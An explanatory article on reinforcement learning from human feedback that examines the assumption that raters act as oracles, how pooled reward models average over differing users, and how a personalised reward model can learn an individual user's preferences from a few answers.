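# Learning individual users' preferences when RLHF can no longer treat people as oracles

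## What does standard RLHF assume about the people who give feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on a reward learned from people's judgements. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Somebody has to write the reward function, the rule that turns behaviour into a number. That is easy for a board game, but nobody knows how to write one for "give a helpful reply". Most people can, however, look at two replies and tell which they prefer. In RLHF, people make these comparisons, a program learns a reward function from them, and the agent trains against the learned function.

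RLHF took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used it to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Developers later applied it to large language models, including those behind ChatGPT.

Raters supply the judgements used in training, but most users of the finished agent never rated anything. A developer can buy a hundred thousand comparisons from raters, while a user may answer only a handful of questions before losing patience. The standard mathematics leaves out this difference because it treats the person as an oracle, which in computer science means a black box that returns an answer whenever a program queries it. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF "assumes the existence of an oracle" and give a human labeller as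 the example. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the term, describing a "human oracle" that compares two stretches of behaviour at each step.

### The pipeline

RLHF for a language model starts with a model that can already follow instructions. The developer samples two responses to a prompt and shows them to a rater, who marks one as better. Each of these judgements is called a comparison. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how companies now collect comparisons. A developer signs a contract with a data vendor, they agree on detailed written instructions, and the data arrive in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer a response, on a five- or eight-point scale, but reward-model training commonly uses only which response they preferred.

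Next the developer trains a reward model, a function r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score. A comparison contains no score, so this step needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

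The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a large gap gives a probability near 1. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to every reward would change nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, summed over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

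Suppose the prompt is a question about descaling a kettle, response A is three lines long, and response B fills a page. The partly trained reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted chance that a rater picks A is σ(1.0), or about 0.73. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient nearly three times as large. Over many ratings of this pair, the gap settles at 1.0 if 73 in 100 favour A.

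In the last step the developer trains the language model itself, which reinforcement learning calls the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the average of

r(x, y) − λ · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy in training gives response y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model (its average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models), and λ sets its strength. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.3 for a response that training has made twenty times more likely. Without a penalty of this kind, the policy can start to produce text unlike anything the raters judged. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that human feedback covers a minuscule part of all possible prompts and responses, and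 that reward models often give wrong scores outside that part.

### Five assumptions in one

The oracle assumption is that people's answers are unlimited, free, consistent except for random noise of a known form, unchanging over time, and interchangeable between people. Any of these five parts can fail while the others hold, and each enters the RLHF pipeline at a particular stage.

Standard RLHF assumes **unlimited answers** when it collects feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues' generic RLHF algorithm runs for a preset number of rounds, and in each one the program generates queries, stores the oracle's answers, refits the reward model and trains the policy further. The algorithm has no step for a person who stops answering. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) formalizes the same idea by defining a preference oracle as a function the learner can query with a prompt and two responses to get a number between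 0 and 1. Developers have to keep going back to the raters because an improving policy produces behaviour that nobody has judged yet. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, agents playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so they rallied forever. Lambert describes the same need in language models, where comparisons work best if the responses come from the current family of models.

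Standard RLHF assumes that answers are **free**. The objective above penalizes the policy for drifting but has no term for the burden of answering a question. Developers do budget for feedback, and Lambert puts a smaller data contract at about $500,000. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues priced 5,000 labels at roughly five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. In both cases the developer pays the rater, whereas a user who answers a question gives up time and is interrupted. A few non-standard models do include a cost for answering, such as one from 2023, described by Kaufmann and colleagues, in which the cost of each query depends on who answers it.

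**Consistency up to known noise** is built into the Bradley–Terry formula. One way to derive the formula is to suppose that a person has a fixed value for each response, perceives both values with random error from a bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), and picks whichever looks higher. Errors are then more common the closer the two responses are in value. The formula also assumes that these errors aren't biased in any direction, which is doubtful. Kaufmann and colleagues review evidence that wording, question order and earlier examples systematically bias people's answers, and that raters of language models tend to reward an assertive tone over factual accuracy because accuracy is harder to check. Collecting more comparisons reduces random error but not a shared bias towards confident prose, which the reward model learns as a preference.

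Standard RLHF assumes that preferences are **unchanging**, because the reward function r(x, y) doesn't take time as an input. Comparisons from the first and last weeks of collection are treated as evidence about the same function. Christiano and colleagues did discard old labels in their Atari experiments, training on only the latest 3,000, but they did this because the agent's behaviour had changed rather than because they expected raters to have changed their minds.

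*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small study in which people compared chatbot responses to their own past queries. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same response 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% for pairs where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% for slight preferences, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences.

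Noise alone could produce this whole effect, even if nobody's preferences had changed. Ignoring ties, a person with stable preferences who picks the response they favour 80% of the time will agree with their own earlier answer 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. One repeat per pair cannot separate noise from change, but the result does show that a single answer is weak evidence of what someone prefers.

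The last part, **interchangeable people**, comes from what the database leaves out. Christiano and colleagues stored each comparison as two clips and a choice, with no field for who chose. This was reasonable for their tasks, since the contractors applied written rules and so ought to be replaceable. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, the better clip was the one in which the robot's centre moved further right, with height as the tie-breaker. No comparable rule settles how long or how blunt a reply should be. In the kettle example, 73 answers in 100 favoured the short reply. That figure could come from one rater who wavers or from a crowd in which 27 people firmly want the full page, and the fitted gap is 1.0 in both cases.

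Standard RLHF assumes that raters are interchangeable, and developers work to make this true. Chaudhari and colleagues note that evaluators need training to agree with one another, and that the resulting average may match no single person's preferences. Even after a screening that favoured people who agreed with the researchers, labellers for InstructGPT, an early RLHF language model from OpenAI, agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, according to figures that Kaufmann and colleagues collect. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) drops the assumption and derives an error bound for reward models that adapt to individuals. The bound depends on the number of raters as well as the number of comparisons.

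Lindner and El-Assady (2022) challenge several of these assumptions together in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*. (The Boltzmann distribution generalises Bradley–Terry to choices among any number of options.) They argue that a model of human feedback has to be personal, contextual and dynamic. Novices and experts can reliably judge different things. A doctor may weigh a system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. Energy and motivation change over a session, and people learn about the system as they use it. This is a position paper that lists open research questions and has no experiment, so it does not establish how much harm the simple models do. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) go further in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. They include a person's knowledge and exhaustion in their formal description of feedback, and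 acknowledge that a true reward function might not exist where judgements are subjective and inconsistent.

### Why the assumption was convenient

Lindner and El-Assady also explain that researchers use the simple models mainly to keep learning tractable. It is hard to see how an algorithm could learn a good policy from answers with unmodelled biases.

There is also a practical reason for this assumption, which is that reinforcement learning needs feedback faster than any person could supply it. The Atari agents trained for 50 million timesteps, and each step needed a reward. People supplied 5,500 comparisons of clips 25 timesteps long, so they saw at most about half of one per cent of the training. The reward model scored everything else. Once fitted and frozen, a reward model has the properties of an oracle. It can score millions of outputs at almost no cost, and it gives the same text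 the same score every time, however many it has already scored. Treating raters as a noisy version of such a function justifies replacing them with it.

The assumption also made experiments easier to run. If a researcher already knows the true reward for a task, such as the score in a game, a short script can replace the human rater. Christiano and colleagues compared their human contractors with such a "synthetic oracle", which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, they compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 scripted ones. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted labels to equally efficient, except on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant. There they did clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to favour an upright robot. On most of the seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels did about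 as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often matched 3,300 scripted ones. The researchers suspected that labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace of the work explained the weaker results. The comparison is rough because each human result came from a single run and, on two of the robotics tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback.

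Many later studies used scripted teachers instead of people. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) objected in *B-Pref* that a perfect teacher is unrealistic, and built a benchmark with six scripted teachers. Each teacher judges pairs of short clips by a known reward, and five of them have one flaw each.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
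| Stoc | Picks at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it errs more on close pairs |
| Mistake | Picks correctly, then flips 10% of its answers |
| Skip | Gives no answer when both clips earn too little reward |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the two totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning |

The Myopic teacher has a short memory within each clip and carries nothing over from one question to the next. It gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it, so a step ten before the end counts about a third as much as the last one.

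Lee and colleagues ran two leading algorithms against these teachers on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms learned fairly efficiently from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers. On one hard task, walking on four legs, allowing ties and skipped questions worked better than forcing a choice. But both algorithms often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers, which sometimes give wrong answers. An error rate of one in ten is low compared with the retest figures above, so these results are a reason for caution about methods that had looked good on perfect labels.

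Lindner and El-Assady called B-Pref a promising step but criticised it because the flaws it gives its simulated teachers are based on neither human data nor research on cognitive biases. The teachers also keep most of the oracle assumption. The Skip teacher declines a question only when both clips are bad, regardless of how many questions it has already answered. Each teacher's reward function stays fixed, and all teachers in a run have the same preferences.

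Some language model research still uses scripted feedback. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, took all its preference choices from a simulator. The simulator uses a large reward model trained on real human feedback to score two responses, converts the scores into a Bradley–Terry probability, and picks the winner at random according to that probability. It is far more complex than a game score, but its noise has exactly the form that the learning algorithm assumes. The same simulator also graded the finished models.

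### Ten questions from one person

RLHF researchers do know that human feedback is expensive. Christiano and colleagues tried to ask as few questions as possible by choosing the clips on which several reward models disagreed most, although on some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random. Ji, He and Gu design an algorithm to reduce this expense by asking fewer questions in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier methods of this kind cut the number of labels by a factor of two to five. Their own method matched standard RLHF trained on 200,000 simulated choices while using fewer than 20,000.

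The standard noise model, Bradley–Terry, already assumes that raters make mistakes, and researchers have loosened it further. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice, which lowers the predicted probability in the kettle example from 0.73 to 0.71. Others multiply the reward gap by a rationality coefficient β, which is high for a careful rater and near zero for one who guesses. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) doesn't assume an underlying reward, so a rater may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But its algorithm still queries a preference oracle throughout training.

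These methods still need far more labels than a user who will answer ten questions can provide. The tenfold reduction leaves 20,000 labels, which is two thousand times too many, and the reductions are in the total supplied by a whole pool of raters. A method that picks the most informative questions for learning one shared reward function won't necessarily pick the ones that distinguish this user from the others.

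The noise model relies on having many comparisons. In a set of 20,000, related comparisons correct individual errors. A user who picks the favoured response 80% of the time will give ten error-free answers only about 11% of the time, and ten answers are too few to show which ones were wrong. The user's choices alone also can't determine the rationality coefficient β, because doubling β and halving every reward gives the same choice probabilities. Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating β requires a calibration task for which the person's true reward is already known.

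Ten error-free answers to two-way questions can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, kinds of user. If only four in five answers are correct, each gives about 0.28 bits of information instead of one, and ten answers can reliably distinguish only about seven kinds. That is far too little information to fit a reward model with billions of parameters from scratch, so nearly all the information it uses to predict a new user's preferences has to come from sources other than that user's answers.

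## What does pooled feedback leave out about an individual user?

A pooled reward model is a single model fitted to all raters' comparisons without recording who made them. It works well on questions where people agree. When they disagree, it favours whatever does best across the pool, and an agent that knows which user it is serving can do better.

### The cost of choosing before the user is known

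*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, by André Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind, measures this cost with a simple game. An agent must choose between two responses, A and B. Each user has some probability z of preferring A, and z differs from user to user. In the first version of the game, the agent chooses and then a random user arrives. The agent's best plan is to give everyone the response with the higher average support, which satisfies the user with probability

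max( E z, 1 − E z )

where E stands for the average over users. In the second version, the agent learns who the user is before choosing. It can then give each user the response that this user is more likely to prefer, and it succeeds with probability

E max( z, 1 − z )

which is never lower.

Suppose 60% of users prefer A with probability 0.9 and the other 40% prefer it with probability 0.2. The average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, so always giving A satisfies 62% of choices. An agent that can identify each user's group gives A to the first group and B to the second, which satisfies 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 86%. The smaller group gets the entire benefit, because its share of satisfied choices rises from 20% to 80% while the larger group gets A either way. Mixing the responses in proportion to their popularity, with A 62% of the time and B 38%, satisfies only 53% of choices.

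Pooling loses nothing when all users favour the same option, even if some favour it more strongly than others. If the second group preferred A with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2, both versions of the game would give 78%. The same paper shows that when all users have identical preferences, a model that distinguishes between them can at best match a pooled one, and will generally need more data to do so.

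The 86% is also a ceiling, reached only when the agent knows which group the user belongs to. If the agent guesses wrong, it satisfies only 14% of choices. If its guesses are equally reliable for both groups, they have to be right more than two-thirds of the time for the agent to do better than giving everyone A.

### What a pooled reward model estimates

The game has only two responses, but a reward model has to rank many. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what ranking the model learns when raters differ. Hidden context is the paper's term for anything that affects a person's answer but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following or the day of the week.

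A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the probability that it beats another response, averaged over the other responses and everyone who might be judging. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to assign any score to any response.

The pooled model's ranking can differ from majority preference. Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 45% rank them B, C, A. Response A beats each of the others 55% of the time, for a Borda count of 0.55. B beats A 45% of the time and always beats C, for a count of 0.725. The pooled model therefore ranks B highest, although most raters prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would have ranked highest. B may well be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but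 an individual in the majority would still rather have A. Raters can also exploit the rule, since A would win if the 55% pretended to like B least.

Comparisons also leave out how much each option matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to omit it. If 80% of students lose 1 point of value from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 points, showing it is worth 3.2 points on average but loses 80% of comparisons. If the low-income students gained only 2 points, showing it would be worth −0.4 on average, yet the comparison results would be the same. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average value from comparisons with hidden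 context, however many it collects. Ranking responses by comparisons does match ranking them by average value when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every response.

One proposed remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each response. It was tested on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the model, the response explained 89% of the variation in scores after training on the helpfulness data alone, and 77% after training on the harmlessness data alone. Training on both together, without labelling which was which, lowered the figure to 53%. The model can therefore show that a hidden factor is affecting the scores. A developer can then make the system cautious about responses with a wide range of scores, but the range doesn't show where a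 particular user falls within it.

### What the data would need to contain

As the kettle example showed, a database without rater names can't distinguish a divided crowd from people who all waver. Developers can tell them apart by comparing two answers from each person. In the 60/40 example, if everyone were alike and picked A 62% of the time, a person's two answers to this kind of question would match 0.62² + 0.38² = 53% of the time, compared with 76% if there were two groups. This comparison requires a stable identifier for each rater and more than one judgement from each. The identifier can be an arbitrary number that doesn't reveal who the person is.

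It also helps if many people judge the same prompts. If each person judges only their own, it's hard to tell whether someone who keeps choosing long responses likes length or asks questions that need long answers.

The best response may depend on facts about the user that the prompt leaves out, but knowing those facts doesn't settle what the user wants. In the main part of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 participants compared a response that drew on stored information about them with one that didn't. When the personalised response was generated with an instruction to use this information where relevant, participants preferred it 38.7% of the time and the other response 41.9%, with the rest ties. When the instruction encouraged as much personalisation as possible, the shares were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had selected pairs in which the stored information made a large difference,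 so these figures don't describe typical queries. A language model given the same stored information predicted participants' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time.

Other people aren't a reliable substitute for the user either. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), human judges compared responses from a particular user's point of view. They agreed 94.4% of the time on the original prompts and 40.0% on versions personalised to that user. The second figure comes from a small subset and varied enormously, but the judges' comments suggest the task was harder because they had to keep track of more requirements on behalf of someone whose tastes they might not share.

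Developers seldom ask the same person to judge the same response twice, so it is hard to tell whether a preference is stable or passing.

The table compares five sources of preference data. The figures for HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), and those for Reddit TL;DR come from *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026).

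| Dataset | People judging | Comparisons | Typical number per person | Main strength or gap for studying individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 169,352 | Unknown | No rater identifiers; one rater per prompt |
| Chatbot Arena | Public visitors | No fixed total | No set number | Visitors come and go; they can declare a tie |
| Reddit TL;DR | 40 after filtering | About 150,000 | About 3,750 | Many answers per person, all about summaries |
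| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 19, over 6 conversations | Detailed profiles; one rater per prompt |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 67, over 26 conversations | 2,582 prompts judged by at least 10 people each |

HH-RLHF averages nearly 1,500 comparisons per rater, which would be plenty for studying individuals if the public version recorded who made each one. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website for comparing models rather than a fixed dataset. Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, has by far the most data per person. But 40 people are too few to represent the variety of users an agent might meet, and choices between summaries are weak evidence of how someone wants to be advised or corrected.

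*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was built to study differences between people. It contains 8,011 conversations, collected in late 2023, between 21 language models and 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. Participants first filled in a survey about their background, values and how they wanted an AI to behave. They were then asked to have six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial. They wrote their own prompts, saw up to four responses, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". A pseudonymous identifier links every rating to the participant's profile.

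The survey gives some idea of where pooling is likely to hide differences between users. Most participants agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were much more divided on whether an AI should reflect their values, with ratings spread across the scale and an average of 54. But what people wrote in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave for their choices in conversation, so a survey profile can't replace actual judgements. A model also can't learn much about preferred length from PRISM, because the researchers told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer.

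Cai and colleagues compared a pooled reward model with five earlier methods for personalising reward models. On PRISM, with six conversations per person, the pooled model predicted people's choices 64.4% of the time, and none of the five methods did better. On Reddit TL;DR, with 100 comparisons from each training rater, the best of the five reached 68.3%, against 67.8% for the pooled model. Cai and colleagues' own method did somewhat better on both datasets, at 65.3% and 69.6%. These small gains could mean that people in these datasets mostly want the same things, or that there is too little data to show how they differ.

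Zhang and colleagues found that data was also thin because the candidate responses were too similar. In their example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One person may want a reply that draws on religious faith and another a secular one, but if all the candidate replies are secular, no choice between them can reveal this difference.

To see how common this is, they surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Participants chose between four responses to everyday prompts, three of which the researchers had edited to express different values. People's choices varied widely within each country. The 21 language models they tested, by contrast, produced English responses that matched the values of only 41% of people. When a model generated four responses independently, the set usually contained none that reflected traditional values. (The human spread is partly noise, since each person's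 score on a given dimension came from only about seven choices. People choosing entirely at random would also have had varied scores.)

When the researchers asked one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%. They then used four standard methods to train or prompt models towards particular values. The methods barely worked with PRISM's original responses. For the methods that involved training, the new responses raised the win rate against the untrained model from near chance to about 70–90%. A language model both made the choices and graded the results, so the experiment shows that varied responses make preferences easier to learn, but not that real users would be happier with the trained models.

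Community Alignment applies this lesson. Its raters come from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and about two-thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the four responses were written together to differ from one another. Raters judged responses to both preset prompts and their own, and explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. The median rater had 26 conversations, over four times the median in PRISM.

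### Why one person's answers vary

Even with ideal records, a person's answers would not be fully consistent. Studies of RLHF data more often report agreement between different people than the consistency of one person's answers. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites agreement rates of 63% among Anthropic's early raters and 76% among OpenAI's. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of raters gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 response pairs.

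Two people with identical preferences will agree only about as often as one person agrees with themselves, so such figures can't show on their own how much people's preferences differ. In the repeat study described earlier, people matched their own previous choice only 68% of the time. If raters in general are that inconsistent, identical preferences would produce roughly the 63–76% agreement found between them. The figures come from different tasks and can't be compared exactly, but they show why a measure of disagreement between people needs to be paired with a measure of each person's consistency.

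Someone might answer the same question differently for several reasons. The simplest is **random error**, such as a lapse of attention or a misclick, which is the kind of noise the Bradley–Terry model handles best.

**Near-ties** are different, because when two responses are about equally good, either choice is reasonable and the person has no mistake to correct. Lambert's textbook shows two responses that ChatGPT offered for comparison during ordinary use and notes that their content was very close. Ties also explain most of the disagreement in the study of 209 pairs. The two groups gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5% of pairs, and in the remaining disagreements one group saw a difference where the other saw none. In the repeat study, people were less consistent when their preference was slight, which fits this pattern, though with only 29 slight and 46 strong preferences the gap could be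 due to chance. Getting a true near-tie wrong does the user very little harm, but a forced choice records it as a preference like any other, and a model with only ten answers to learn from may infer a preference the user doesn't have.

Sometimes the person has no preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people will answer questions they have no opinion on. They searched PRISM for people who had rated an identical response more than once. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 repeats with scores at least 15 points apart and attributed 25 to the lack of a real preference. These 44 cases were chosen because they were inconsistent, so they don't show how common inconsistency is. PRISM participants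 also saw up to four responses side by side, and the same greeting might look better or worse depending on the others.

That would be an example of **dependence on context**, where a real preference shifts with the circumstances. Ghafouri and colleagues found a clearer case in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They picked three pairs of prompts that they considered the same in meaning but worded differently. In 70.8% of cases, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 16.7% they differed by more than 30. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

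A rater's feedback can also depend on what they believe about the AI's abilities. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly and much worse if it doesn't. In their study, changing participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. A user who has just watched an agent make a mistake may therefore give different answers from one who trusts it, even if both want the same outcome.

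A person can also **misread the question**. When a response merely repeated the prompt, one PRISM participant scored it 47 the first time and 1 the second, and Ghafouri and colleagues suspect careless reading the first time. More subtly, a rater can consistently understand the question differently from the person who wrote it. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Repeating the question won't expose this, because both raters will give steady answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the HH-RLHF team as saying that they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit".

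Finally, people **change their minds**, though the evidence suggests that this explains only a small part of the inconsistency over short periods. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years. Their ratings and rankings of the same four conversations identified the same favourite only 68.8% of the time, and hardly anyone can have changed their mind between rating and ranking in one sitting. Most (92.0%) still agreed with what they had originally written about how an AI should behave, but broad statements are easier to keep agreeing with than particular choices, so this doesn't show that people's choices are stable over two years.

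### Why averaging helps a pool but not a single user

Pooling reduces much of this noise. Think of an answer as the sum of four parts: what people generally prefer, how this person differs from them, the effect of the circumstances, and random error. If m raters give n answers each to similar questions, and the circumstances vary independently from answer to answer, the variance of the average around the general preference is

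(variance between people) / m + (variance from circumstances and error) / (m × n)

With thousands of raters, the differences between people and their errors both average out to close to zero, so the pool gives a precise estimate of what people generally prefer. But an agent serving one user needs to learn how that user differs from others, and averaging removes this information.

If each person slightly prefers A to B, picking it 60% of the time, and 1,000 people give one answer each, A is virtually certain to win a majority. If one such user answers ten equivalent questions, A and B tie about 20% of the time, and B wins about 17% of the time. Stronger preferences are easier to detect. If a user picks A 80% of the time, B wins a majority of ten answers less than 1% of the time.

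That would be good enough if the agent had only one thing to learn. But a user has preferences about length, tone, technical detail, how often the agent should ask for confirmation, and more. If ten answers are split evenly across five of these preferences, the agent gets two answers about each. For a user who picks the favoured option 80% of the time, both answers are right 64% of the time, both are wrong 4%, and they contradict each other the other 32%.

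Ten answers from one sitting also share their circumstances, so a user in a hurry may lean towards the shorter response in all of them. If the errors in any two answers from the same sitting have correlation ρ, n answers contain as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.3, ten answers are worth about 2.7 independent ones. Pooled answers come from thousands of sittings, so the effects of different users' circumstances tend to cancel out.

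Neither approach removes the shared biases described earlier, and Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of another in PluriHarms. Raters with above-average inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the others did, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this pattern may come from the rating scale, since a person who gives nearly everything a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If the pattern is real, collecting more ratings from the same kinds of people would make the pooled average more precise but no more accurate.

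The agent could ask a single user the same question again in a different week. Matching answers would be some evidence of a stable preference, but each repeat uses up one of the few questions the user is willing to answer.

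## How can a few answers be enough to learn a person's preferences?

A few answers can be enough if the agent already knows how people's preferences tend to differ and only has to work out where this user fits. It can learn those differences from many thousands of comparisons made by raters.

### Telling two types of user apart

Suppose half of all users want short replies and half want full ones. Each answer to the agent's questions points to the user's true type with probability 0.75, independently of the other answers. An answer that points to "short" multiplies the odds of that type by 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, and one that points to "full" divides them by 3. Opposite answers cancel, so the odds depend only on how many more answers point to one type than to the other. If three more point to "short", the odds of that type are 3³ = 27 to 1, a probability of 27/28, or about 96%.

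If the agent stops as soon as either type leads by three, it picks the right type 27 times in 28. The true type's final lead is 3 when the agent is right and −3 when it is wrong, so it averages 3 × (27/28 − 1/28) = 2.79. Each question adds an average of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 to that lead, so the agent needs an average of 2.79 / 0.5 = 5.6 questions.

Noisier answers mean the agent must ask far more questions. If each answer points to the right type with probability 0.6, it changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A lead of seven gives odds of 17 to 1, still short of 96%, and a lead of eight gives 25.6 to 1, or 96.2%. The right type's final lead averages 8 × (0.962 − 0.038) = 7.4, and each question adds 0.2 to it on average, so the agent needs about 37 questions.

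The agent also needs more answers when there are more possibilities. If users differ in five unrelated ways, each with two equally common options and each needing its own questions, the agent needs 5 × 5.6 = 28 questions even with the more reliable answers, and it gets all five right only 0.964⁵ = 83% of the time. A few answers are enough only when there are few possibilities and the noise is moderate.

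An agent can ask a person fewer questions if it already knows what other people prefer. If nine in ten users want short replies, the odds that a new user does too start at 9 to 1, which is equivalent to a lead of two answers in favor of short replies before the agent has asked anything.

### Shared features and a user vector

Real users don't come in two types, but they may still differ in a manageable number of ways. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, the paper by Barreto and colleagues, builds a personalised reward model on this idea. It assumes that everyone judges responses by the same features and that people differ only in how much weight they give to each one. User h's reward is

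r_h(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), w_h⟩ = φ₁(x, y) · w_h1 + … + φ_d(x, y) · w_hd

Here φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers, called features, that describe response y to prompt x. The user vector w_h holds one weight per feature, which is positive if the user likes the feature and negative if the user dislikes it. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is the sum on the right.

Suppose there are two features, brevity and warmth. In the kettle example, suppose the three-line reply scores (2.0, 0.0) and the full page scores (0.5, 1.0), a difference of (1.5, −1.0). Ana's user vector is (1.0, 0.5), so her reward gap is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that she picks the short reply with probability 0.73. Ben's vector is (−0.5, 0.5), which gives a gap of −1.25 and a probability of 0.22.

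In practice nobody writes the features down. A neural network computes φ, and training fits the network and all the raters' vectors together. For each comparison by rater h, the loss is

loss = −log σ( ⟨φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected), w_h⟩ )

This is the Bradley–Terry loss from earlier with the new reward function. (The paper's version omits σ and takes the logarithm of the inner product, which is undefined when the inner product is negative.) Raters don't have to explain their choices.

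When a new user arrives, the developer freezes φ and fits only w_h to the user's answers. This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes from a weighted sum. The problem is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. With 32 features, the developer has to estimate only 32 numbers from the user's answers, instead of the two billion in the network that Barreto and colleagues used.

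A new user, Cleo, starts with the vector (0, 0) and picks the full page about descaling a kettle. The chosen response's feature scores minus the rejected one's are (−1.5, 1.0). One training step of size 1 adds (1 − σ(0)) = 0.5 times this difference, which moves Cleo's vector to (−0.75, 0.5). If two replies to any other prompt are equally warm and one scores a point higher on brevity, the model now predicts that Cleo picks the shorter one with probability 0.32. One answer about kettles changes the predictions for tax forms and holiday plans because the model scores replies to every prompt on the same features.

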